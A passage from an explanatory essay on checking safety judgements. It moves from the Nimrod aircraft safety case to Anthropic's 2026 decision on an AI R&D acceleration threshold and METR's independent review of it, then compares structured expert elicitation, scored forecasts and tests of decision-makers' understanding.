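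The Nimrod had a safety case whose purpose was to find such dangers. BAE Systems drew it up between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports properly.

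Kroll and colleagues describe the same pattern in other industries, where staff treat risk management as an end in itself. A program could have caught one symptom by keeping the Nimrod's safety case marked incomplete while any hazard remained open. But staff who thought the aircraft was safe could have passed this check by typing "risk acceptable" beside each hazard. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents that were easy to understand.

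AI may make this problem worse. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. A language model can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands.

### Anthropic's threshold decision

Frontier AI companies now publish documents that resemble safety cases. One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument in eight numbered claims. The seventh, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, is a judgement that it hasn't overlooked an important danger.

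In November 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether AI was speeding up its research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company crosses the threshold if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

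The judgement changed within a few months:

- In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two.
- On 5 November, the evaluator METR judged that the public version of this report understated the acceleration. By METR's calculation, figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.
- On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but that this was uncertain.
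- On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The last two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Well-informed people disagreed about how the same rule applied to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings on later data that Anthropic had crossed it by early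 November. She works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation.

Software could have checked that nobody had altered the data and that 1.97 is less than two. But a measurement error of 1.5% would reverse that comparison, and the real uncertainty was much larger. METR's estimate for October was also about two, with a range that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as roughly 1.3 to 3. No proof could have settled these questions:

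- What counts as progress? METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities in general.
- How fast would the research have gone without AI? Nobody can rerun the year to find out.
- How much of the acceleration came from AI, and how much from extra staff and computing power?
- What will future models be able to do?

Deciding on the basis of expectation was probably sensible, because a company that waits to observe a doubling will take precautions late. Benchmarks measure models after the research behind them has finished, and Anthropic acknowledged in a filing on 2 November that it had recognised a significant past acceleration only afterwards.

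But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them because Anthropic redacted them.

### Comparing ways to check judgement

Independent review can uncover facts that a company's own account leaves out, as METR's did, but it depends on access and the freedom to publish. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data that Anthropic provided and interviewing employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the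 evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

An October review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, but even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers can't know whether a company has blocked less favourable ones.

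A reviewer can also be wrong, so it helps to ask several experts in a structured way. In a typical procedure, each expert writes down an estimate privately, reads the others' reasons without their names, and then estimates again. This makes the experts less likely to defer to the most senior person. The estimates also show how confident the experts are. Ten researchers who are 55% sure and ten who are 95% sure lean the same way, but a company might take very different precautions in the two cases.

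Roger Cooke's version of this method also tests the experts by asking them to give ranges for some questions whose answers the organiser already knows. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true answer nine times out of ten gets more weight than one whose ranges contain it four times out of ten. The refund company could ask its fraud examiners about last year's losses before asking them to estimate next year's. The method works less well for a new kind of AI system, because few questions with known answers resemble the one the experts need to answer about it.

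Recorded predictions test judgement on the question itself. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who really believes the probability is q expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

Suppose Anthropic had recorded an 80% chance that a named measure of progress would show a doubling by the end of 2027. The forecast would score 0.04 if the doubling happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Anthropic could keep the forecast secret at first by publishing only its checksum, as the refund company could do with its fraud rule. A single score would be weak evidence of Anthropic's judgement, so a series of scores would be more useful. Anthropic would also need to specify in the forecast what happens if it deliberately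 slows down, since that could prevent the doubling.

Scoring judgements against outcomes is almost useless for rare disasters. The chance of ten years without a fatal accident is 99% if the yearly risk is one in a thousand, and still 90% if it is one in a hundred. The Nimrod's long record was therefore weaker evidence of safety than its owners thought.

For such risks, one can at least test whether decision-makers understand the argument. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a statement claiming that they understand enough to make the decision, then take tests to support it. The tests cover the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and how the decision is framed. For each subject, decision-makers have to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

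Before signing the safety case, the refund company's finance director might have to predict what the software will do if an approver withdraws an approval after payment. She might also have to describe a wrongful refund that satisfies every proof. If she can't think of a case like the forged invoice for 480 euros, she isn't ready to sign.

Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but haven't yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions. The company could start to find out by comparing directors' test results with the scores of their recorded predictions.
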